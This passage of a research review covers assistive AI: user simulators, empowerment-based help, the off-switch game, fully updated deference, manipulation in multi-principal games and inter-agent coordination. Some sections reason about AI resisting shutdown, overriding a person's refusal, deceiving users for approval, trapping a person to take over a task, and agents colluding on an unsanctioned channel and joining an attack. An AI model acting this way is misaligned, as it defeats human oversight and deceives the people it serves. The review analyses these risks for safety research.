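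The reward also differs from the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal. In the best version, the simulated user rates every reply from 1 to 5, and the assistant learns to raise its average rating. This brings back a weakness of RLHF, because an unhelpful reply can still satisfy the person who rates it. The simulator's ratings also only roughly matched people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.38 across 909 conversations.

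### Learning the habits of a simulated user

When a language model plays the user, the assistant may learn how to help that model instead of people. Even if the two share no secret code, the assistant can come to expect that users will always answer its questions and always object to its mistakes.

Real users often don't object. In Naous and colleagues' data, a model labelled about 14 percent of people's follow-up messages as criticism of the assistant and about 1 percent as praise. Someone who notices that a reply is incomplete may rephrase the request instead of objecting. REVOIR's user model assumes that dissatisfied users will correct the assistant, which is why acting first can look so attractive. In the lake-house example, acting first was worth 0.97 if the person always corrected a mistake. If the person corrects it only half the time, acting first is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 =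 0.835, and asking first is better.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the problem with a language version of cross-play. They trained assistants in the same way but with different simulated users. Some were language models told to play a person, and one was a model fine-tuned on messages from real people. Only the assistant trained with the fine-tuned model generalised to other simulators. Giving the role-playing models detailed personas helped but did not close the gap, and using larger models did not help. Suh and colleagues argue that simulators should be judged by how well the assistants trained with them work with real people.

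Role-playing models are also poor at predicting what people will type. In one of Naous and colleagues' comparisons, a role-playing model was about as uncertain of the next word or word fragment as if it had 13 equally likely options, compared with about 3 for a simulator of the same size trained on real conversations.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took some precautions against this problem. REVOIR simulates the user's answers with a different model and different instructions from those that control the simulated user in the test. In another test, on factual questions, the user sometimes gave replies such as "I don't remember exactly", which REVOIR's user model did not account for. When a fifth of the replies were like this, REVOIR was still the most accurate method or within 0.004 of it. Ta and colleagues tested two models with cooperative, vague and contradictory users. Qwen 3.5 Flash identified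 the right intention 71 percent of the time with cooperative users and 67 percent with each of the other two kinds. Llama 4 Maverick succeeded about 77 percent of the time with all three, but it needed 2.5 rounds of questions with contradictory users instead of 1.6.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also had nine people from their university read finished conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. These readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, mostly on answers that both accepted. They would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. None of the nine talked to REVOIR themselves, and the researchers left that test for future work.

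## Can an assistant help without inferring a goal at all?

An assistant can help someone without guessing their goal by making it easier for them to reach whatever goal they have. Clearing a blocked door, for example, helps a person reach any of the rooms behind it. Researchers measure this kind of help with *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005.

### Counting influence in bits

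Empowerment measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next. It uses *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about a later state S′:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

Here s is the current state and H is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. The original definition of empowerment takes the highest value that any way of choosing actions could produce.

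Suppose a box blocks the only door of a person's room. Whatever the person does, they will still be in that room a minute later, so they have log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment. If the assistant moves the box, the person can stay or walk to any of three other rooms, and their empowerment rises to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Outcomes add to empowerment only if the person's actions affect them. If a conveyor belt carried the person to a random room whatever they did, they could still end up in any of the four rooms, but their empowerment would be 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

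*Effective empowerment* is the mutual information when people act as they actually do. Someone who goes to the kitchen 97 percent of the time and to each of the other three rooms 1 percent of the time has only about 0.24 bits of effective empowerment, even though every door is open.

### When the guess about the goal is wrong

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed Assistance via Empowerment, which trains assistants to increase a person's empowerment. In their opening example, a robot controls four doors and the person wants to go through door C. If the robot tries to infer the goal and gets it wrong, it opens door B. A robot that maximises empowerment instead opens both B and C. It has no reason to open the other two, because one is too small for the person and the other leads to the same place as C.

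They tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials. The average number of steps in successful trials is in brackets.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
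| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither moved again. The empowerment assistant always freed the person, but the person took longer to reach the goal. Inference was better when the list of goals was short and correct.

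Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander with an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. One version of the copilot was trained with a small bonus for keeping the craft easy to control. Calculating ease of control exactly was too slow for live play, so the bonus depended on how widely the craft's final positions varied across ten random simulations. People landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this version and 17 percent of the time with the same copilot trained without the bonus.

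During training, both copilots also earned rewards for landing at the right site, so the study tested empowerment only as an addition to a task reward. When the empowerment bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

### Learning which actions matter

Random simulations become less useful as the number of possible futures grows. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead trained neural networks to estimate effective empowerment from experience. One network scores how likely a future state is, given the current state and both players' actions. Another does the same without seeing the person's action. The difference between the scores estimates

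log [ P(future state | state, both actions) / P(future state | state, assistant's action) ].

The estimate is large when the person's action made that future much more likely. The assistant learns by reinforcement learning, with the estimate as its reward.

On the block grid with more obstacles, the new method did better than Du and colleagues' method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers then paired the assistants with a simulated cook in Overcooked, which had learned by imitating people. These are the average scores:

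| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in every kitchen, but the baselines were weak. The random assistant beat reward inference by 30 points in Cramped Room and roughly matched it elsewhere. The comparison also left out coordination methods such as FCP, which train with the true reward. In one game, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then followed the cook by adding another, although finishing the soup in a second, nearly full pot might have been quicker.

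### Does more empowerment mean more reward?

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and what the person wants. For a noisily rational person and a sufficiently long horizon,

√E ≤ (β/e) J.

E is effective empowerment, β is how consistently the person picks the best action, and e is about 2.718. J is the person's average reward across all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. If E is 0.25, the average reward is at least 0.27 when β is 5 and at least 0.07 when β is 20. An assistant that increases E raises this minimum but may not raise the reward itself.

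The theorem assumes that goals are spread evenly over outcomes, so no state is more likely than another to be the one the person wants. In Minecraft, a random jumble of blocks would be as likely a goal as a cottage. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show what can happen when goals are not spread evenly. A person has three moves and one of four goals, and there is also a board of seven switches that nobody cares about. The assistant can make either the switches or the goals respond to the person:

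- With the switches on, the person can flip one of seven or do nothing on each move, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits.
- With the goals on, the person can reach one of four goals on any of the three moves, or none. That makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits.

An assistant that maximises empowerment in the original sense turns on the switches, and the person never reaches a goal. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment can avoid this if it learns from people who pursue all four goals. These people ignore the switches, so the influence they actually use is 0 bits with the switches on and 2 bits with the goals on. But if everyone pursued the same goal in the same predictable way, that influence would be 0 bits in both settings.

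Myers and colleagues say that the argument can work for other distributions of goals if the assistant also favours states that people are more likely to want. The designers then need to know which states those are, so they still need some knowledge of people's goals.

The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached. The proof uses this to argue that the current state stops mattering far enough into the future. A game that keeps restarting can satisfy the assumption, but a real kitchen can't, because burning a soup can't be undone. The assumption therefore fails for irreversible changes, where protecting people's options matters most.

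### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Coding assistants often start well and then write a large block of code based on a wrong guess. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to write only what the programmer would predictably have written. Writing obvious code gives a programmer little influence over the rest of the program, so the assistant writes it and leaves the choices that matter more to the programmer.

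For each place in a collection of programs, the method picks the longest continuation of i tokens (words or word fragments) that satisfies

−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η.

A language model supplies the probability P. With η = 0.32, the continuation as a whole must have a probability above about 0.8. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5, the first three together have a probability of 0.86, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.43, so the assistant learns to stop after the third.

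Unpredictability is only a rough stand-in for empowerment because it just sets an upper limit on how much the next piece of text influences what follows. For example, a variable name can be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does.

The training data came from 4,138 programming problems, with solutions written by the language model Gemma 3. Ellis and colleagues tested the assistant on 554 new problems with Gemma 3 playing the programmer. The baselines included untrained models, models limited to 10 or 20 tokens, and models fine-tuned to write continuations of fixed or random length. The new method led to more correct programs than any baseline. One assistant, based on a small Llama model, had more than twice the success rate of its strongest baseline. The method also led to more correct programs when a larger Llama model played the programmer.

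Eighteen people then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. The baseline was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens.

| | Empowerment assistant | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

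Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. But they rejected more than nine in ten of its suggestions. The assistant used η = 4, which allows continuations with a total probability as low as about 6 percent. The study did not compare the assistant with one that inferred the programmer's goal or asked about it.

People's preference for an assistant is also only weak evidence that it gives them more control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users approved more of interactions with greater potential to disempower them. Its definition of disempowerment includes having inaccurate beliefs about reality, which can't be detected by counting reachable states.

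### When more options are not what people want

A person can have too many options to use well. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, respond by measuring which goals a person could actually attain. If C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, with a discount for delay, the person's power is

log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ.

The suggested value for ζ, the exponent on each success probability, is 2, which favours reliable options. A person who can certainly reach any of four rooms has 2 bits of power. If every attempt fails half the time, that person has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Adding items to a menu stops helping once people start choosing the wrong ones. For a noisily rational person with β = 3, the best menu has about 19 items.

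An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), trained a robot with a similar objective on a small grid. In all five runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way without guessing where the person wanted to go.

A person with a clear goal may want the job done even if that closes off other options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that protected those choices would work against the family. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground, in which the assistant gives more weight to goals the person seems likely to have. The more it learns about those goals, the more it behaves like an assistant in an assistance game.

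Heitzig and Potham also predict that their robot would usually let people pause it but would stop them from destroying it, because losing the robot would permanently reduce what those people could do.

### What happens to everyone else

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with boxes and walls. They trained assistants to serve only the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 generated layouts.

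| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Empowerment is therefore not the only method that harms bystanders. Goal inference was significantly worse in the last two rows. The researchers think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant had already allowed for this interference, because it calculated empowerment assuming the bystander would move at random. Other assistants stayed on the bystander's goal or left the bystander trapped in a corner.

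Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of 106 layouts where the original empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward.

Heitzig and Potham protect the least powerful person more strongly. For people with power I₁, I₂ and so on, their total is

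−log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξIₕ).

With ξ = 1, if two people each have 1 bit of power, the total is 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, the total stays below 0 however much power the other gains. This rules out some trades that a plain sum would allow, but someone still has to choose ξ and decide whose power to count.

### Why conventions still matter

Suppose four buttons take a person to four rooms, and the assistant swaps the buttons so that each one leads to a different room than before. Every button still determines where the person goes, so empowerment remains 2 bits. But a person who doesn't know about the swap ends up in the wrong room every time, as with the swapped code in the paperclip game. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with making the same point in 2022 about shuffled keys on an interface.

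Heitzig and Potham's measure can detect the swap because the person no longer reaches the room they wanted, but it needs a model of which button a person with each goal would press. Although their robot forms no beliefs about the person's actual goal, it could still make mistakes if that model is wrong.

Effective empowerment also depends on the partner's behaviour. Myers and colleagues' assistant learned through trial and error with a simulated cook, and no real people took part. Their theorem assumes that the person chooses well given how the assistant will act, so the two have already adapted to each other. Du and colleagues trained each copilot for 50 games with the person it was helping. They also tested every copilot with four simulated pilots, but their main results give only the best copilot for each pilot, so we can't tell much from them about how a copilot would do with a stranger.

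The coding assistant had not trained with the 18 programmers, so its study is better evidence about first meetings. The assistant could read the code they had already written, and they could reject a bad suggestion. But it had used solutions to competitive programming problems to learn what is predictable. Ellis and colleagues warn that everyday code often has a different style and may need a better predictor.

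## Does goal inference make coordination research matter for AI alignment?

The argument that goal inference links coordination research to AI alignment has four steps:

1. Alignment is about getting AI systems to do what people want.
2. In zero-shot coordination, the designers give the agent the reward, so they have already settled what people want.
3. In an assistance game, the agent has to find out what the person wants.
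4. Hiding the reward is therefore what makes coordination research relevant to alignment.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definitions, and step 1 is close to how most researchers use the word. But the conclusion also depends on the assumption that research helps alignment only if it deals with finding out what people want. An assistant also has to act on the goals it infers while working with a person whose habits it hasn't learned.

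### Coordination as part of an assistance game

Rohin Shah, who worked on the 2019 Overcooked experiments, argued that year that any alignment approach based on assistance games would need research on coordination. An assistant has to learn a person's preferences and coordinate with them, and deep reinforcement learning struggled to do both at once. Shah therefore suggested studying the two problems separately. Researchers usually remove the second player and study preference learning alone, but the Overcooked experiments studied coordination alone by giving the agent the true reward.

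Shah called these arguments after-the-fact rationalisations of the research, and wasn't sure that assistance games were the right approach. He guessed that the experiments would help safety mostly by getting more researchers to study AI systems that work with people, and so to run into the problems sooner.

Later results support the claim that coordination is necessary. In the paperclip game, a robot that has the right prior but the wrong code earns less than half what it would earn by ignoring the person. A robot that assumes the person is working alone can hit the inference ceiling, however rational the person is. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the Overcooked work to explain why an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may do badly with real people.

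How much coordination research matters for an assistant depends on the task, though. AssistanceZero needed a realistic human model, but it didn't need a way to choose between equally good codes, because someone who wants a wall can show this by starting to build it.

### Critch's scores

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, was sceptical of both fields. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he scored each area by how much new work in it would help prevent AI risks comparable to human extinction. He called the scores entirely subjective.

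| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety |
|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 |

Preference learning scored low because companies have their own reasons to pay for it, such as modeling customers well enough to sell them products and show them advertisements. Critch expected it not to be neglected at all by 2030. He also thought progress in preference learning, and in alignment generally, would bring powerful AI systems into use sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties about them. He expected companies to use multi-agent reinforcement learning mainly to run fleets of fast-interacting machines, which could themselves endanger society.

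On these scores, adding goal inference to coordination research does little for safety, since it adds a subject scored 1 to one scored 2. But the categories don't fit the research in Overcooked and Minecraft very well. Critch's multi-agent category covers several AI systems and no people. Experiments with human partners are closer to human-robot interaction, which he scored at 6. He valued that field because it makes researchers think about real people and their vulnerabilities, although he warned that some of its research is about how to deceive people. By that reasoning, including human partners in the experiments matters more than hiding the reward.

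Critch's low score for preference learning also depends on how companies decide when to release a product. Suppose a company releases its assistant once the assistant understands 95 percent of requests. Better goal inference lets the company release it sooner, but the assistant still misunderstands 5 percent of requests at release. Critch thinks release decisions work roughly like this. In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that developers weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so they will release more reliable systems if reliability becomes easier to achieve.

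Christiano also gave a more direct argument for alignment research. AI systems may become much more competent than people and try to do things that nobody wants. This becomes less likely if developers can better control what their systems try to do.

Shah replied to Critch too, in a published summary of the post. He had estimated a 10 percent risk of existentially bad alignment failures if nobody made a special effort to prevent them. His estimate was that low mainly because companies already have strong incentives to avoid such failures, so he and Critch might agree about the incentives. Shah disagreed with ranking preference learning so far below governance, because he was much more optimistic that governance would turn out well by default. This is a disagreement about forecasts, and experiments with an assistant in a kitchen or a block world provide little evidence about who is right.

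### Would the assistant still have a reason to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the assistant's reward depends on the true goal instead of the user's approval. Suppose a coding assistant can't fix a bug. If it admits this, the user approves 30 percent of the time. If it says that the program works, the user approves 80 percent of the time. Training on approval therefore favours the false report. If the reward comes from tests that the user can't see, the program fails them either way, so the false report earns no extra reward. The researchers suggest training coding assistants with hidden tests of this kind, which would give the assistants a reason to look for bugs that the user would miss.

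Training still needs a source for the goal. Hidden tests can provide it for some programs, as blueprints did in Minecraft. For ordinary conversations, the judge would be another language model, and here Laidlaw and colleagues make only the weaker prediction of "less incentive for deception". If a false report fools the judge 10 percent of the time and an honest one gets no reward, training still favours the false report.

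A shared goal doesn't make honesty valuable in itself, either. Suppose a builder stops to fix any crooked wall, even when finishing the roof would earn more points. An assistant could then raise the pair's score by hiding the crooked wall until the roof is done, deceiving the builder to serve the builder's own goal.

The warning about assistants rewarded only for their own actions also bears on the relevance argument. Suppose a house needs 100 blocks and an assistant places 27 of them. With a shared reward, the pair earns 100 points whoever places each block, so the assistant has no reason to get in the person's way. If the assistant scores only for its own blocks, it earns 27 by helping and could earn 100 by trapping the person and building the house alone. The assistant needs to infer the blueprint in both cases. Whose actions count toward the reward makes the difference in safety, and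 goal inference would make an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks better at taking over.

### Why an uncertain assistant might accept shutdown

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that wants to maximise the person's reward but doesn't know what it is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It can:

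- act at once, which earns U
- switch itself off, which earns 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off

If the person allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting is never worse than the other two choices. Compared with the better of them, it gains

min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }.

The first quantity is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

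*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's book. A robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the hotel is equally likely to have any value to Alice from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees 60 percent of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

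Rob needs a human model here too, since Alice's answer is useful only if it depends on what she wants. If the off switch were triggered at random, waiting would never be better than both alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

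Adults make mistakes as well. Neth supposes that Alice's answer has a small chance of being the opposite of what she prefers, perhaps because the line is bad or she is fooling herself. The table shows how often she can be wrong before Rob does better by booking without asking. The hotel values and the results in the first two rows come from Neth, except for the 31 percent. That figure and the third row extend the same calculation.

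| Possible value of the hotel | Book at once | Ask, if Alice is always right | Error rate above which booking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

In the second row, Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice would like the hotel. If she gives the wrong answer 2 percent of the time, Rob would book it even after she says no, because a mistake by Alice is a likely enough explanation. Neth accepts that this is reasonable if Rob started with sensible beliefs. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs may be just as hard.

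Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### What happens once the assistant is confident

The table also shows a tension in the safety argument, because an assistant that gets better at inferring goals has less reason to defer to the person. Goal inference narrows the range of values that Rob considers possible, which reduces what Rob gains by asking.

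Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes how an AI system might resist shutdown even before it is confident. *Arbital* was a website for explaining ideas in mathematics and AI alignment. Suppose an AI thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts on blue paperclips, and its programmers run for the off switch. It concludes that blue was wrong and gives each of the other two goals a probability of one half. Its options might then be worth the following, on a scale where 100 is the best possible result:

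| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Make half red paperclips and half yellow staples | 50 |
| Accept shutdown and let people pursue the right goal themselves | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which goal is right, then pursue it | 95 |

The AI would accept shutdown if only the first two options existed, but the third gives it a reason to resist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged this limitation in 2016. In their game, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide.

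Making the AI believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people doesn't help. The AI accepts shutdown because it expects people to pursue the right goal afterward, and if they do, it can learn the goal from their behaviour.

The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange about this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that the AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given all the better goals a starting probability of zero. He added that if the true goal is missing but a very similar one is included, people might still get 99.9 percent of the value they would have had, probably far more than they could achieve alone. He also pointed out that continuing to observe can do harm. If observing might block a railway line, for instance,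 an uncertain AI should ask about that too.

Yudkowsky answered that, even without becoming certain, the AI can reach a point where more evidence isn't worth collecting. He expects that, at that point, any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave the AI with a goal very far from human values.

Astral Codex Ten identifies the main question as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that it can't correct. Small examples show that this is possible. An assistant that considers only cottages and towers will never discover that the person is building a bridge, and Armstrong and Mindermann's results show that watching more behaviour doesn't fix a wrong assumption about how people choose. These examples don't show how far wrong an assistant would go with a broad and carefully chosen set of possible goals, which is where Russell and Yudkowsky disagree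 most. The objection is still serious for anyone who wants uncertainty about goals to act as a backup. Switching the assistant off matters mainly when goal inference fails, but if it fails because of a wrong starting assumption, the assistant may become confident anyway and resist being switched off.

Other researchers have tried different ways to make AI systems accept shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to maximise a person's reward, which nobody knows how to ensure. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing the modified goal accepts updates and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of safety rewards directly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) stays closer to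 assistance games, treating shutdown as a special case of one. Its robot can block or cause its own shutdown, and one requirement is that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task don't depend on each other.

Even a well-aligned assistant may resist if it knows something the person doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Garber and colleagues with showing this in a more general version of the off-switch game. In the hotel example, Rob may know that the price has just dropped but have no way to tell Alice. If Rob expects her to refuse because of the old price, it can serve her better by booking without asking. This problem arises because they can't share what they know about the hotel, even though Rob knows exactly what Alice wants.

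### When several people want different things

In an assistance game, an assistant helps one person, and both want the same result. This changes when the assistant serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise a combined measure of everyone's reward, such as the sum, while each person tries to maximise their own.

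Suppose Ann and Ben share a building site and value three possible buildings as follows.

| | Cottage | Tower | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

If the robot learns these values, it builds the tower. But Ann can act as if the cottage is worth 1 to her and everything else is worth nothing. The totals then appear to be 1 for the cottage, 0.55 for the tower and 0.45 for the bridge, so the robot builds the cottage. Ann gets 0.60 instead of 0.40, and the true total falls from 0.95 to 0.60.

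Fickinger and colleagues used a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that this is hard to avoid. Suppose people care much more about what the robot does later than about what they earn while showing it their preferences, and the robot's rule involves no chance. Then each person is sure to have a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do only if the rule allows just two possible outcomes or lets one person decide.

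Another test used a robot that applied inverse reinforcement learning to demonstrations from two simulated people in a small grid. One person valued the grid's three features at 0.9, 1 and 0. Honest behaviour was that person's best strategy when the other person wanted only the first feature, but a misleading demonstration was better when the other person wanted only the third.

People lose less by misleading the robot when little of their reward depends on their own actions. In a second paper whose title also begins *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) studied people who first do some of the work themselves. If they earn a large enough share of their reward through that work, it reveals their true preferences, because they would lose too much reward by pretending. This protection is likely to weaken as AI systems do more of the work. For example, someone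 who lays one block of a house and leaves the rest to a robot loses very little by choosing the wrong block to mislead it.

### When training produces a different objective

All these results assume that the assistant is trying to maximise the person's reward. Shah noted in 2019 that assistance games may not solve *inner alignment*, the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues the objective its designers trained it for. Goal inference doesn't remove this problem, because a system can learn to predict accurately what people want while pursuing something else.

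Astral Codex Ten explains why this is difficult with current methods. Designers train a neural network by strengthening whatever produced good scores, and that process has no obvious place to write "be uncertain about what the person wants, and try to achieve it". Russell objected that this problem applies only to systems made entirely of deep learning, whereas AlphaZero, for example, combines a neural network with conventional tree search. Yudkowsky agreed that some such systems seem to pursue simple goals in well-defined environments, but doubted that much more general systems would do the same.

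AssistanceZero is the kind of hybrid Russell had in mind, but the finished assistant worked just as well with its search turned off, using a network trained to copy the search's moves. Even if the network copies those moves well on ordinary houses, it may not weigh the possible goals the same way in unfamiliar settings.

### Relevance without goal inference

Coordination research can also matter for safety when nobody's goal is in doubt. Suppose two friends ask their AI assistants, made by different companies, to book a table for the two of them at a particular restaurant on Friday. Both assistants understand the request perfectly. If each flips a coin to decide whether to book, the friends will end up with two tables or none half the time. The assistants need a way to settle who books, and learning more about what the friends want wouldn't give them one. Language-model agents already fail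 at some very simple games of this kind.

Coordination failures could have much worse consequences than a double booking. Critch thinks the most interesting work in multi-agent reinforcement learning is on agents that are trained separately, have competing objectives and can communicate, because AI systems from different institutions will probably meet under similar conditions. Commenting on Critch's post, Christiano suggested that AI systems that reliably served their users could take part in existing institutions, such as markets and democracies, on people's behalf. He agreed that those institutions would need improving, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

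Critch answered that making each system serve its own user better doesn't necessarily make society healthier, and might hasten a destructive outcome. He wants AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users, which requires them to be transparent and visibly fair. He added that the largest share of his estimate of existential risk came from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. If Christiano is right, goal inference would contribute more and new coordination methods less, but two assistants booking the same table for their users would still need to agree on which one calls the restaurant.

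Researchers don't treat goal inference as a requirement when they classify their own work either. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, lists AssistanceZero alongside two of the empowerment methods that are designed not to infer the person's goal.

But more coordination is not always safer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they developed shared signals such as HOLD and STOP. It also found that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Critch warned in 2020 that research on cooperation among machines could make it easier for them to collude and leave people out.
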